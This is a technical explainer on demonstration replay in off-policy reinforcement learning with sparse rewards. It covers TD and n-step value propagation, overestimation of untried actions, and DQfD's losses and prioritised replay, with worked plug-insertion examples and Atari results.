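# Demonstration replay in off-policy reinforcement learning with sparse task rewards

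## Sparse success rewards, off-policy learning and replay buffers

Demonstration replay is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. The agent keeps recordings of others, usually people, doing the task and trains on them repeatedly, along with records of its own attempts. Researchers use it mostly when the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero until the agent completes the task or some counted part of it. A sparse reward is easy to specify but very hard to learn from, because until the agent first succeeds, the reward doesn't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones.

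Pushing a plug into a socket is a task of this kind. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm on four versions of the task (a rigid peg, a computer drive, a springy plastic clip and a cable) and repeated the clip version on a physical arm. They describe the natural reward as 1 if the part is in and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, the robot received 10 when the tip of the plug came within a small tolerance of its goal, which ended the attempt. Using a reward of 1 instead simplifies the arithmetic without changing the reasoning.

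### States, actions and Q-values

At each step, the robot reads a state, s, which consists of its joint positions and velocities, the torques on its joints, and the locations of the plug and socket. It sends an action, a, which in the simulated tasks is a set of joint velocities. It then receives a reward, r, and reaches a next state, s′. Together these form one transition, (s, a, r, s′), and a replay buffer stores only transitions.

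A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible, but each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for inserting a plug on the 25th step is worth 0.99²⁴, or about 0.79, at the time of the first action.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, take as their starting point:

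$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here R is the reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The final push that seats the plug has a value of 1, and the move that sets it up has a value of 0.99.

The robot does not know P, so it cannot solve the equation directly. It can only nudge its estimates towards agreement with each transition it sees. For each transition, it calculates the temporal-difference (TD) error, δ, which is the target that the transition suggests minus the current estimate:

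$$\delta = \underbrace{r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a)$$

The TD update then adds αδ to the estimate, where α is a step size. When s′ ends the attempt, the term with γ drops out. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.1. A move in mid-air has a TD error of 0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its Q-value doesn't change. The move that seats the plug has an error of 1, so its Q-value rises to 0.1. All the estimates therefore stay at 0 until the robot seats the plug for the first time.

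A robot has too many possible states to list in a table, so a neural network estimates the Q-values. The target of each update includes the network's own estimate, so the target shifts as the network learns. The usual remedy is a target network, a copy of the Q-network that supplies the estimate for the next state and changes only occasionally. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned Atari games from screen images, uses a target network and compares the Q-values of 18 joystick actions. Joint velocities vary continuously, so their Q-values can't be compared one by one. DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), the algorithm that Vecerik and colleagues started from, therefore uses a critic network to estimate Q-values by TD updates and an actor network to choose actions. Training adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate for the actor's chosen action, so a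 critic that estimates zero for every action gives the actor no direction in which to improve.

### Why chance does not find the socket

Either a demonstrator or the agent's own exploration has to produce the first success. The standard way to explore is to act at random some of the time. An ε-greedy agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest, while DDPG adds noise to the actor's output. Early in training, the ratings are uninformative, so behaviour is close to random.

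In the insertion experiments, the human demonstrations averaged about 25 steps, or 5 seconds. Imagine that one action in five is right at each step and that a single wrong one spoils the attempt. The chance of 25 right actions in a row is (1/5)²⁵, about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Kinder odds per step help enormously, but they have to be very kind:

| Chance of a right action at each step | Chance of 25 in a row | Average attempts for one success | Time at 5 seconds each |
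|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 47 billion years |
| 1 in 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 34 million | 5 years |
| 9 in 10 | 7% | 14 | 70 seconds |

The model is crude because a real arm can wander off course and recover, and many paths end in the socket. The true odds are therefore much better than those in the top row, but the exponent carries over. Lin (1992) made the general point in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* that learning time grows without limit as the probability of reaching the goal by luck approaches zero.

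Random exploration can also fail to find any reward in practice. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a chatbot to book cinema tickets, with 39 possible actions per turn. A learner that explored randomly did not complete one booking in thousands of conversations. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down two ladders, cross a suspended platform, jump a monster and climb another ladder to reach the first reward, a key. An ε-greedy agent, which picks among 18 actions every four frames, is unlikely to complete this sequence by chance. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) write that the agent also fails because the game has no penalty for standing still, so its replay memory fills up with transitions in which nothing happens.

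One way to deal with sparse rewards is to add a shaping reward, a denser reward that guides learning towards the goal, such as one that grows as the plug nears the socket. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes the potential-based form, in which the extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here Φ is a score the designer gives each state, and adding the reward does not change the best policy.

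A plain distance reward has no such guarantee, and insertion is a hard case for it because the plug can reach the goal at the bottom of the socket only through the opening. In early trials by Vecerik and colleagues, DDPG with a simple distance reward quickly brought the plug to rest against the outside of the socket, close to the goal in a straight line, and never explored around the opening. They got a shaped reward to work by splitting it into a reaching phase and an inserting phase, but the weights needed delicate tuning. Demonstrations are an alternative to this kind of shaping.

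### Training on somebody else's transitions

Whether an agent can use a demonstration directly depends on what it is estimating. The TD update uses a state, an action, a reward and a next state, regardless of who chose the action. If a person steered the plug into the socket mouth, the transition is as good evidence of what steering does there as one in which the agent chose the action. Learning from actions that the current policy did not choose is called off-policy learning. DDPG is also off-policy, since its critic estimates the value of state-action pairs and uses the actor's own choice only for the next state.

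An on-policy method estimates how well the current policy does from the actions that policy takes, so including actions from other policies distorts the estimate. Lin explains this with an early actor-critic design whose critic rated states rather than state-action pairs. If the robot has learned to steer gently at the socket mouth, replaying an old transition in which it rammed the rim from that same position lowers the position's value, even though the robot would no longer ram the rim. Q-learning keeps separate values for ramming and steering, so replaying the old transition doesn't lower the value of steering.

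A demonstration makes an on-policy learner overestimate the value of a position, because the demonstrator succeeds from there but the robot's current policy would still fail. In principle, the learner can correct for this by weighting each step by the ratio of its own policy's probability of taking that action to the demonstrator's. But a human demonstrator can't supply action probabilities, and an untrained policy would give most of the demonstrated actions a weight near zero.

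Replaying old actions can harm even off-policy learning when it uses a neural network instead of a table, because an update for one state and action also disturbs the estimates for others. Lin filtered out old actions that the current policy would rarely choose and tested several cut-offs. The actor-critic did best when it replayed only actions with at least a 20% chance under the current policy. The Q-learner did about equally well with cut-offs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, but badly with no cut-off. Lin did not filter lessons from a teacher, reasoning that those actions were nearly optimal.

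Lin's paper also describes experience replay. Earlier learners used each transition once and discarded it, which wastes data when some transitions are rare or hard to obtain. A replay buffer stores transitions, and the agent draws batches from it for repeated updates. DQN draws them at random, which also breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive transitions. Storage matters more when rewards are sparse because the one transition in which the plug went in stays available for many updates, long enough for its value to reach the steps before it.

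### What a demonstration has to contain

To go into the buffer, a demonstration needs the same fields as the agent's own transitions, and its actions must be ones the agent could have issued. In the simulated insertion experiments, a person moved a real arm by hand, and a simple controller drove the simulated arm to match its joint positions. The controller issued commands in the agent's action space, so its transitions could go straight into the buffer. For the physical task, the person guided one arm while a second arm did the inserting, so that the human hand didn't alter the dynamics the robot would later face on its own. A video of someone plugging in a cable could not be used this way because it doesn't record joint velocities. The states must match as well. Lin warned that people and robots sense different things, so an action that is sensible given what a person sees may be a poor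 choice given what the robot can measure.

Every transition needs a reward label, even when the reward is zero. Vecerik and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations per task in 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. At 25 steps per demonstration, that is about 2,500 transitions, of which only 100 have a non-zero reward.

If the reward labels are missing, the actions can still be used for behaviour cloning (BC), which is supervised learning of the demonstrator's action in each demonstrated state. BC needs no reward and no trial and error, but the learner cannot discover that a demonstrated action was a mistake. Lin noted that, in practice, copying requires an expert teacher who covers most of the situations the agent will meet and is available when a new one arises. A learner that replays taught lessons and works out the value of each action can learn from a mediocre teacher, and even from failures.

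### Demonstrations in reinforcement learning before 2017

Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* (1996) used demonstrations to initialise parts of a learner, without a replay buffer. After five demonstrations of swinging a pendulum upright, a learner with an initialised policy pumped well from the start but took as long as an untrained one to learn to balance. Only a learner that rehearsed inside its own model of the physics gained clearly, and it needed two or three trials. A real robot arm balanced a pole in one trial after a 30-second demonstration, compared with 10 to 20 trials without one. However, Schaal's tasks gave feedback at every step, so they provide little evidence about sparse rewards. Two replay methods followed in 2016. Replay Buffer Spiking, by Lipton and colleagues, pre-filled a ticket-booking chatbot's buffer with 100 conversations from a crude rule-based program that succeeded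 18.3% of the time. Human Experience Replay, by Hosu and Rebedea, kept about five and a half hours of a person's play of Montezuma's Revenge in a separate memory and built each training batch from 16 human and 16 agent transitions.

For the chatbot, a single successful conversation in the buffer could get learning started, and adding more did not steadily help. The reward was not purely sparse, since the chatbot received 40 for success, −10 for failure and −1 for every turn. Exploration still mattered a good deal afterwards. With the same successful conversations in the buffer, an ordinary DQN finished at about 27% success, while a version that explored where its estimates were uncertain reached about 50%.

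In Montezuma's Revenge, Human Experience Replay barely improved on random play, scoring 218 against 177.1. Random play scored at all only because the test games began from points a human had already reached. Hosu and Rebedea attribute the low score to rewards being so rare in the game that even hours of human play contain few rewarding transitions. Their other method, which restarted the agent from saved moments of human play, scored 379.1. The insertion example shows why restarting might help: a robot that starts five steps from success needs about 3,000 random tries on average rather than 3 × 10¹⁷. But the restarting agent trained for 50 million frames and the replaying agent for only 15 million, so the gap in scores is hard to interpret.

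Later methods varied the losses, rewards and sampling used with demonstration replay. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) added an imitation loss for discrete actions, and DDPG from Demonstrations (DDPGfD) replayed demonstrations instead of using a shaped reward on robot arms. RLPD returned to sampling equally from prior and online data, with no imitation loss.

Replayed demonstrations may replace a shaping reward, so that engineers can drop the hand-tuned distance terms, or they may only make the first success come sooner. Lin found evidence for both. In a simulated world of food and enemies, taught lessons sped up learning in the harder of two set-ups but made no significant difference to the final score in either. Without a teacher, a robot failed to learn to dock with its battery charger, because it had quickly learned to avoid obstacles and docking requires driving into one. It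 could learn the task after one demonstration and learned it rapidly with four.

It is also unclear how much demonstration replay helps when the success reward is missing or wrong. If the final reward of 1 is removed from every demonstration and the critic values everything at zero, every TD error is zero, so replaying the demonstrations never changes the critic. The robot can still copy the demonstrator's actions, but it can't learn from copying alone whether the plug went in.

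## How a replayed demonstration spreads the success reward to earlier steps

A recorded success has a reward only on its last transition, but the agent also has to learn that the earlier moves were worth making. It learns this during replay, as value passes backwards from each transition to the one before it. For example, a demonstration of inserting a plug might have five moves: lift, carry, align, lower and push. The push seats the plug and earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

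### Five rounds of one-step updates

Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and the step size α is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with its target. In each round, the agent updates all five transitions once, using the estimates from the end of the previous round.

| After round | Lift | Carry | Align | Lower | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
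| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In round 1, only the push's estimate changes. The target for lowering is 0 + 0.9 × 0, because the push's estimate was still 0 when the round began. In round 2, that target becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1, and each later round spreads the value one move further back. After round 5, every TD error is zero, so replaying the demonstration again changes nothing.

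The order of the updates strongly affects how quickly the value reaches the lift. An agent that updated the push first and worked backwards, using each new value immediately, would need only one round. But agents usually draw transitions at random, so the value moves back a step only when the agent happens to draw the transition just before the earliest one that already has a value. If the agent draws one transition at a time from these five, it needs 25 draws on average before the lift has a value.

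Practical step sizes are also much smaller than 1. With a step size of α = 0.1, the push reaches half its final value in 7 rounds, but the lift takes 47. The delay is longer in longer tasks. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Gireesh, Ju and Wang, 2026) estimates that it takes roughly 1/(1 − γ) updates for any signal to reach the first state, which is 100 updates for γ = 0.99.

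### Faster spreading with n-step returns

An n-step return adds up n recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_{t+n}, a)$$

If the attempt ends within those n steps, the last term drops out. An actor-critic method uses the actor's choice of action instead of the maximum. With n = 3, the example takes two rounds:

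| After round | Lift | Carry | Align | Lower | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The 3-step returns for aligning and lowering now include the reward for the push, so both moves get their final values in round 1. The carry's return is 0.9³ times the value of the push, and the lift's is 0.9³ times the value of lowering, so both are right in round 2. The demonstration therefore needs two rounds instead of five. With n-step returns, a demonstration of T steps needs T/n rounds, rounded up. A 25-step plug insertion needs 25 rounds of one-step updates but only three with n = 10, the setting Hester and colleagues used. With α = 0.1 in the five-move example, 3-step returns bring the lift halfway to its final value in 17 rounds instead of 47.

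Hester and colleagues also trained their agent without the n-step loss on two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. Removing this loss lowered the agent's early scores nearly as much as removing the imitation loss did.

### When the recorded actions are not the agent's own

A one-step target uses the recorded action only for the step being updated. An n-step return also includes the rewards that followed the demonstrator's next n − 1 actions, which the current policy might not choose. Suppose the agent discovers that it can press the plug in directly from the align position and earn the reward immediately. Carrying the plug there is now worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and a one-step update gives that value. The 3-step return still follows the recording through aligning and lowering, so it gives 0.9³ = 0.729.

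Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, derived a formula for this bias when both the recorded policy and the current policy, π, are deterministic:

$$B_t^{(n)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \gamma^i \left[\, Q(s_{t+i}, \pi(s_{t+i})) - Q(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}) \,\right]$$

Each term is the difference in value between the action the agent would take and the recorded action. In the example, this difference is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 at the align position, and the discounted bias is 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. The bias is zero when n is 1 or when the agent's policy agrees with the demonstrator's.

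The gap can also be negative. A novice that would drop the plug at the align position would earn no reward from there, yet the 3-step return assigns the carry a value of 0.729. This overestimates what the novice would achieve, but it is a fair estimate of what a competent policy could. The bias from a good demonstration therefore does little harm early in training but becomes a problem once the agent has found a better way to do the task. DQfD and DDPGfD train on both one-step and n-step targets. If the two losses have equal weight, the estimate for the carry settles halfway between 0.729 and 0.9.

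The bias mattered more in some experiments than in others. Yang and colleagues tested Hindsight Experience Replay, which relabels a failed episode as a success for the goal it happened to reach, on simulated robot arms and hands. Performance fell as n grew, more so on a hand-reaching task than on a pick-and-place task. But *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) reports that variants of DQN improved with n-step returns even when they trained only on another agent's stored data.

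More recent results are also mixed. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, tested methods on 25 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards. Their baseline, FQL, trains on recorded data for a million steps and then online for another million. They also tried an "action chunking" version, where the critic rates a sequence of five actions as a unit. The recorded rewards then come from exactly the actions the critic is rating, which removes the bias while still spreading the reward faster. The table gives the final success rates in per cent.

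| Tasks (five of each) | One-step | n-step | Action chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 puzzle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scene | 95 | 70 | 99 |
| Two cubes | 76 | 77 | 100 |
| Three cubes | 18 | 1 | 53 |
| Four cubes | 3 | 36 | 77 |
| All 25 | 58 | 57 | 86 |

On average, n-step returns made no difference, but they helped a lot with four cubes and hurt performance considerably on the scene and three-cube tasks. The advantage of chunking comes partly from the critic and partly from the actor, which commits to five actions at a time, making its exploration more directed.

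*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) found uncorrected multi-step targets more useful. It reports about 27,000 training runs of variants of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. The variant whose critic trained on replayed segments with a weighted average of n-step returns reached the highest peak score on five of seven continuous-control tasks. Longer segments did not help, and no variant improved on the standard algorithm in the seven tasks with discrete actions. The winning variant also used larger batches and a different update schedule. Its segments came from the agent's own earlier policies, which probably resemble its current one more than a human demonstrator's would, so the result only weakly supports using long returns on demonstrations.

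### Actions that the demonstrator never took

The tables above started every estimate at 0, including those for actions that appear nowhere in the demonstration. An untrained network gives arbitrary numbers instead. Add one untried action at the align position, twisting the plug, and let the network's estimate for it be 2. No action can really be worth more than 1. One-step updates now give:

| After round | Lift | Carry | Align | Twist (untried) | Lower | Push |
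|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The target for the carry is 0.9 times the highest value available at the align position, which is the estimate of 2 for twisting. The error reaches the lift in round 2, three rounds before the real reward would have. Further replay can't remove the error, because no stored transition records what twisting does. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest will lift, carry and then twist.

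Even a modest estimate can cause this. Anything above 0.81 permanently outranks the demonstrated move, and even 0.1 outranks it until round 3. Taking the maximum also favours overestimates. If the demonstrator took only one of DQN's 18 joystick actions in a state, the other 17 have no data there. If the network's estimates for those 17 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest will average about 0.9. An actor network has the same weakness, because training steers it towards the action the critic rates highest.

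With 3-step returns, the error for twisting would not spread in this example, because those returns use the maximum only at the lower and push positions. Longer returns leave fewer places for an error to enter, but they don't change the estimate for twisting, so the agent would still twist when it got there.

Trying the action corrects the estimate. If the agent twists and nothing useful happens, the new transition gives twisting a low target, and later updates lower the values of the carry and the lift. This correction can't happen during pre-training on demonstrations alone, which Hester and colleagues say is why pre-training with only Q-learning updates fails. Their large-margin loss pushes the values of untried actions below the value of the demonstrator's action. RLPD instead limits runaway estimates with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic.

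### Why the demonstrations have to stay in the buffer

An ordinary replay buffer has a fixed size and overwrites its oldest transitions, so demonstrations added first are overwritten first. This does little harm once the agent succeeds regularly, because its own successes replace them. But if the agent has never succeeded, the demonstrations hold the only non-zero reward in the buffer, and overwriting them leaves no rewarded transitions from which to relearn the value.

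In a table, the value 0.656 would stay unchanged until the agent updated that entry again. In a neural network, thousands of updates towards zero on the agent's failed attempts also lower the estimates for nearby demonstrated states. Replaying the demonstration raises them again. Vecerik and colleagues keep every transition throughout training, while DQfD overwrites the agent's old transitions but never the demonstrations. Vecerik and colleagues' agent learned the clip insertion from a single demonstration, which contained one rewarded transition.

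The agent may rarely draw a demonstration even if the buffer stores it permanently. If the buffer holds the example's five transitions and 995 from failed attempts, then with α = 1 and uniform random sampling, the value takes about 5,000 draws to reach the lift, or about 160 batches of 32. Sampling demonstrations at a higher rate reduces the number of draws needed.

The direct evidence for keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently is weaker than the argument for it. Hester and colleagues found that DQfD did better on both Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert than Replay Buffer Spiking, which only fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start. They conclude that having the demonstrations initially is not enough. But Replay Buffer Spiking also lacks DQfD's pre-training and imitation loss. Human Experience Replay lacks those too but keeps its demonstrations, and it also did worse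 than DQfD, so permanent storage can't explain the whole difference.

### Computing the values in advance

When a demonstration ends in success and every earlier reward is zero, the return of a move followed by k more moves is γᵏ, which can be calculated without any replay. *Fill in the Blanks* (Basiri Azad and Boedecker, 2025) uses these returns as training targets from the start. In the five-move example, the targets are 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, computed in a single pass without taking a maximum over untried actions. The same values could serve as the potential in a shaping reward, but the paper does not change the reward.

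For small tasks with a table of Q-values, one method fills in the demonstrated entries, sets the others to zero and continues with ordinary Q-learning. It was tested with one demonstration per table on three sizes of FrozenLake, a grid maze with holes in the ice and a reward only at the goal. The agent acted randomly 20% of the time. Regret here is the proportion of actions that differ from the best one. Choosing at random among the four directions gives a regret of 0.75, and perfect knowledge would give 0.15 because of the random moves.

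| Maze | No demonstration | One demonstration, all states equally | One demonstration, states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Hard | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

A single path covers only part of a maze, so the gain is modest when averaged over all states. It is larger over the states the agent visits, because good values along the path keep the agent near it. Surprisingly, the gain was smallest in the easiest maze. The test measures the agent's behavior before any further learning, so it shows that the agent starts out better but not whether it finishes learning sooner.

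SODA, the version for continuous actions, uses neural networks and has to deal with both problems described above. To limit overestimates, its critic sorts values into fixed bins instead of predicting an unrestricted number. If the success reward is 1 and the bins stop at 1, the critic cannot estimate a value of 2 for twisting, although it could still estimate 0.95. To prevent forgetting, SODA keeps the demonstrations in a separate buffer and makes one update from them for each update from the agent's own data.

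With ten demonstrations, SODA learned sparse-reward versions of two standard simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and making a two-legged figure run (HalfCheetah). TD3, a successor to DDPG, failed on both without demonstrations. Drawing half of each batch from demonstrations, but without the computed values, helped only a little. Basiri Azad and Boedecker attribute this to how few transitions are rewarded, even in demonstrations. When they tried 1, 5, 10 and 50 demonstrations, one was enough to solve the task, and more sped up learning. Inefficient demonstrations slowed learning on HalfCheetah and slightly lowered the final score on LunarLander.

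The evidence for SODA consists of learning curves from three random seeds on two fairly simple tasks. The demonstrations came from TD3 agents trained with a dense reward, so the experiments don't show how well SODA works with human recordings. SODA also depends heavily on γ. Over 100 steps, a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.366 with γ = 0.99, but to about 0.006 with γ = 0.95 (the paper's figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is a slip). A value that small is hard to tell apart from the noise of an untrained network.

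The computed values also have the bias of n-step returns in its most extreme form, because they are calculated from the recording through to its end. For an inefficient demonstration, they are only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve. If the agent learns to press the plug straight in from the align position, the recorded return for the carry is still 0.729, and continuing to train on that number would keep the estimate below its true value of 0.9.

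## Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD): four losses for discrete actions

DQfD, which Hester and colleagues built on DQN, adds an imitation loss so that actions the demonstrator never took don't keep high Q-values by accident. It also trains on the demonstrations before the agent takes its first action and keeps replaying them for the rest of training.

### Before and after the first action

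DQfD starts with an untrained network and makes 750,000 updates on batches from a replay buffer that holds only demonstrations. The demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge contain 17,949 transitions, so with DQN's usual batch size of 32, the network trains on each transition about 1,300 times on average.

The target network, which supplies the value of the next state, changes only once every 10,000 updates, or 75 times during pre-training. This limits how far back a reward can spread. In a table of Q-values, one-step targets could carry a reward back only one step per change, or about 75 steps in all, while 10-step targets could carry it about 750. The difference matters in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards may be several hundred steps apart (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018, *Observe and Look Further*). These limits are rough because a neural network also generalises between similar states.

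After pre-training, the agent starts to play, acting at random 1% of the time and otherwise taking the action with the highest estimated value. After each step, it adds the transition to the buffer and makes one update on a batch that can mix demonstrations with its own experience. The demonstrations stay in the buffer permanently.

### The four losses

Each update reduces a weighted sum of four losses:

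$$J = J_1 + J_{10} + J_E + 0.00001\, J_{L2}$$

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, J₁ | Squared one-step TD error | 1 | All transitions |
| 10-step, J₁₀ | Squared distance from the 10-step return | 1 | All transitions |
| Large-margin, J_E | Rating another action above the demonstrator's, or too close below it | 1 | Demonstrations only |
| L2, J_L2 | Large network weights | 0.00001 | The network itself |

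The one-step loss uses double Q-learning, in which the current network selects the next action with the highest estimated value and the target network supplies the value used in the update. If the current network selects twisting the plug because it overestimates the action's value at 2, but the target network's estimate is 0.3, the update uses 0.3. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. The L2 loss discourages overfitting to a small set of demonstrations.

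The large-margin loss is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a) \,\right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

where a_E is the demonstrator's action and l is a margin, which is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. In the plug example, the demonstrator's third move was to align the plug. Suppose the agent can also twist the plug or let go of it there, and the network's estimates are as follows:

| Action | Estimate | Margin | Sum |
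|---|---|---|---|
| Align (demonstrated) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Twist | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Let go | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The highest sum is 2.8, so the loss is 2.8 − 0.81 = 1.99. Training reduces the loss by lowering the estimate for twisting and raising the one for aligning. If the estimate for twisting falls to 0 while the one for aligning stays at 0.81, letting go has the highest sum and the loss is 1.1 − 0.81 = 0.29, even though the agent already rates aligning highest. With aligning still at 0.81, the loss reaches zero only when the estimates for both alternatives are 0.01 or below.

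This loss depends only on the differences between the estimated values of actions in one state. Adding 5 to all three estimates would leave it unchanged, so it can't train the agent to estimate how valuable the position is. The two TD losses do this by relating each state's values to those of the next state. Hester and colleagues argue that the agent needs this relationship to keep improving by TD updates once it starts to play.

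The margin also doesn't measure how much worse the other actions are. For example, waiting for one step at the align position delays success by one step, so its true value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, but the margin loss pushes its estimated value down towards 0.01.

### When the agent finds a better action

DQfD never turns off the margin loss for demonstrations, so it can hold the agent to the demonstrator's choices. Suppose the agent discovers that it can press the plug straight in from the align position and earn the reward of 1 immediately. The TD losses on its own transitions move the estimated value of pressing up towards 1. But each time the demonstration is replayed, the margin loss lowers that estimate and raises the one for aligning.

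The two TD losses pull the estimate for aligning back towards 0.81, with a gradient that grows with the distance, while the margin loss pushes it up with a constant gradient. With all three weights at 1, they balance when 4(Q − 0.81) = 1, which gives Q = 1.06. The estimate for pressing can't exceed its true value of 1, so the agent keeps aligning no matter how often it replays its own experience of pressing. This calculation assumes a tabular Q-function and a fixed target of 0.81. Under those assumptions, a new action can overtake the demonstrator's only if it is worth at least 0.25 more.

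A gap of 0.25 is large when the only reward is a 1 at the end of the task. It would matter much less with a success reward of 10, which Vecerik and colleagues used for plug insertion, because pressing would then be worth 10 and aligning 8.1. Anyone applying DQfD to a sparse success reward therefore has to choose the margin and its weight relative to the size of that reward.

### Prioritised replay and the demonstration bonus

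DQN draws transitions from its buffer uniformly, but DQfD uses prioritised replay, a method from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. It favours transitions with large TD errors, since the agent probably has more to learn from them. The probability of drawing transition i is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

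Here δ is the TD error from the last time the agent replayed the transition, and ε is a small constant that gives transitions with no error some chance of being sampled. The exponent α sets how strongly the priorities affect sampling. An α of 0 gives uniform sampling, and DQfD uses 0.4.

Schaul and colleagues designed Blind Cliffwalk, a test task with a very sparse reward. It is a chain of n states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the attempt, with a reward of 1 at the far end. Random actions succeed with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the buffer contained one rewarded transition and a great many from failed attempts. Prioritised replay learned the correct values in far fewer updates than uniform replay. It also improved DQN's results on 41 of 49 Atari games.

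A weakness of prioritized replay is that the agent updates a transition's stored error only when it replays that transition. If the agent replays lowering the plug before it has learned a value for the push, it stores an error of 0 for the lowering. The true error rises to 0.9 once the agent learns the push's value, but because the stored error is still 0, the agent may not replay the lowering again for a long time.

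DQfD sets ε to 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own transitions, mainly to control how often it draws each. The bonus also ensures that a demonstration with a stored error of 0 soon gets another turn. Because α is only 0.4, the advantage is much smaller than a thousand to one:

| TD error of both transitions | Chance of drawing the demonstration, relative to the agent's transition |
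|---|---|
| 0 | 16 times |
| 0.1 | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 1.04 times |

If the 17,949 demonstration transitions for Montezuma's Revenge shared a replay buffer with one million of the agent's own transitions, they would make up 1.8% of the buffer. Prioritized sampling would draw them 2.3% of the time if every transition had a TD error of 1, and 22% of the time if every TD error were 0.

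Drawing some transitions more often also biases the estimates. To correct for this, the agent multiplies each update by a weight:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

N is the number of transitions in the buffer, and β rises from 0.6 to 1 during training. At β = 1, the smaller updates offset the more frequent draws on average, so the bonus no longer increases the influence of the demonstrations and only spreads it over more, smaller updates.

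Hester and colleagues describe prioritised replay as a way to automatically set the demonstration ratio, the share of each batch drawn from demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the agent drew demonstrations increasingly often during training, while in most other games the rate levelled off. The researchers suggest that demonstrations become more useful in the hardest games as the agent reaches new screens.

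### Results on 42 Atari games

A human played each of 42 randomly chosen games between three and twelve times. The recordings ranged from 5,574 transitions for Road Runner to 75,472 for Q*bert. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with two other agents, averaging four trials of each. One had the same network, prioritised replay and 10-step returns, but no demonstrations, pre-training, margin loss or L2 loss. The other learned only by imitating the human.

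Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the agent without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games, and that agent needed about 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat pure imitation on 39 games and the best human demonstration on 14. The scores below are averages over each agent's best stretch of three million steps.

| Game | DQfD | No demonstrations | Imitation only | Human's best |
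|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 | 34,900 |
| Private Eye | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 | 74,456 |
| Hero | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 | 99,320 |
| Q*bert | 21,793 | 20,694 | 5,134 | 99,450 |
| Road Runner | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 | 20,200 |
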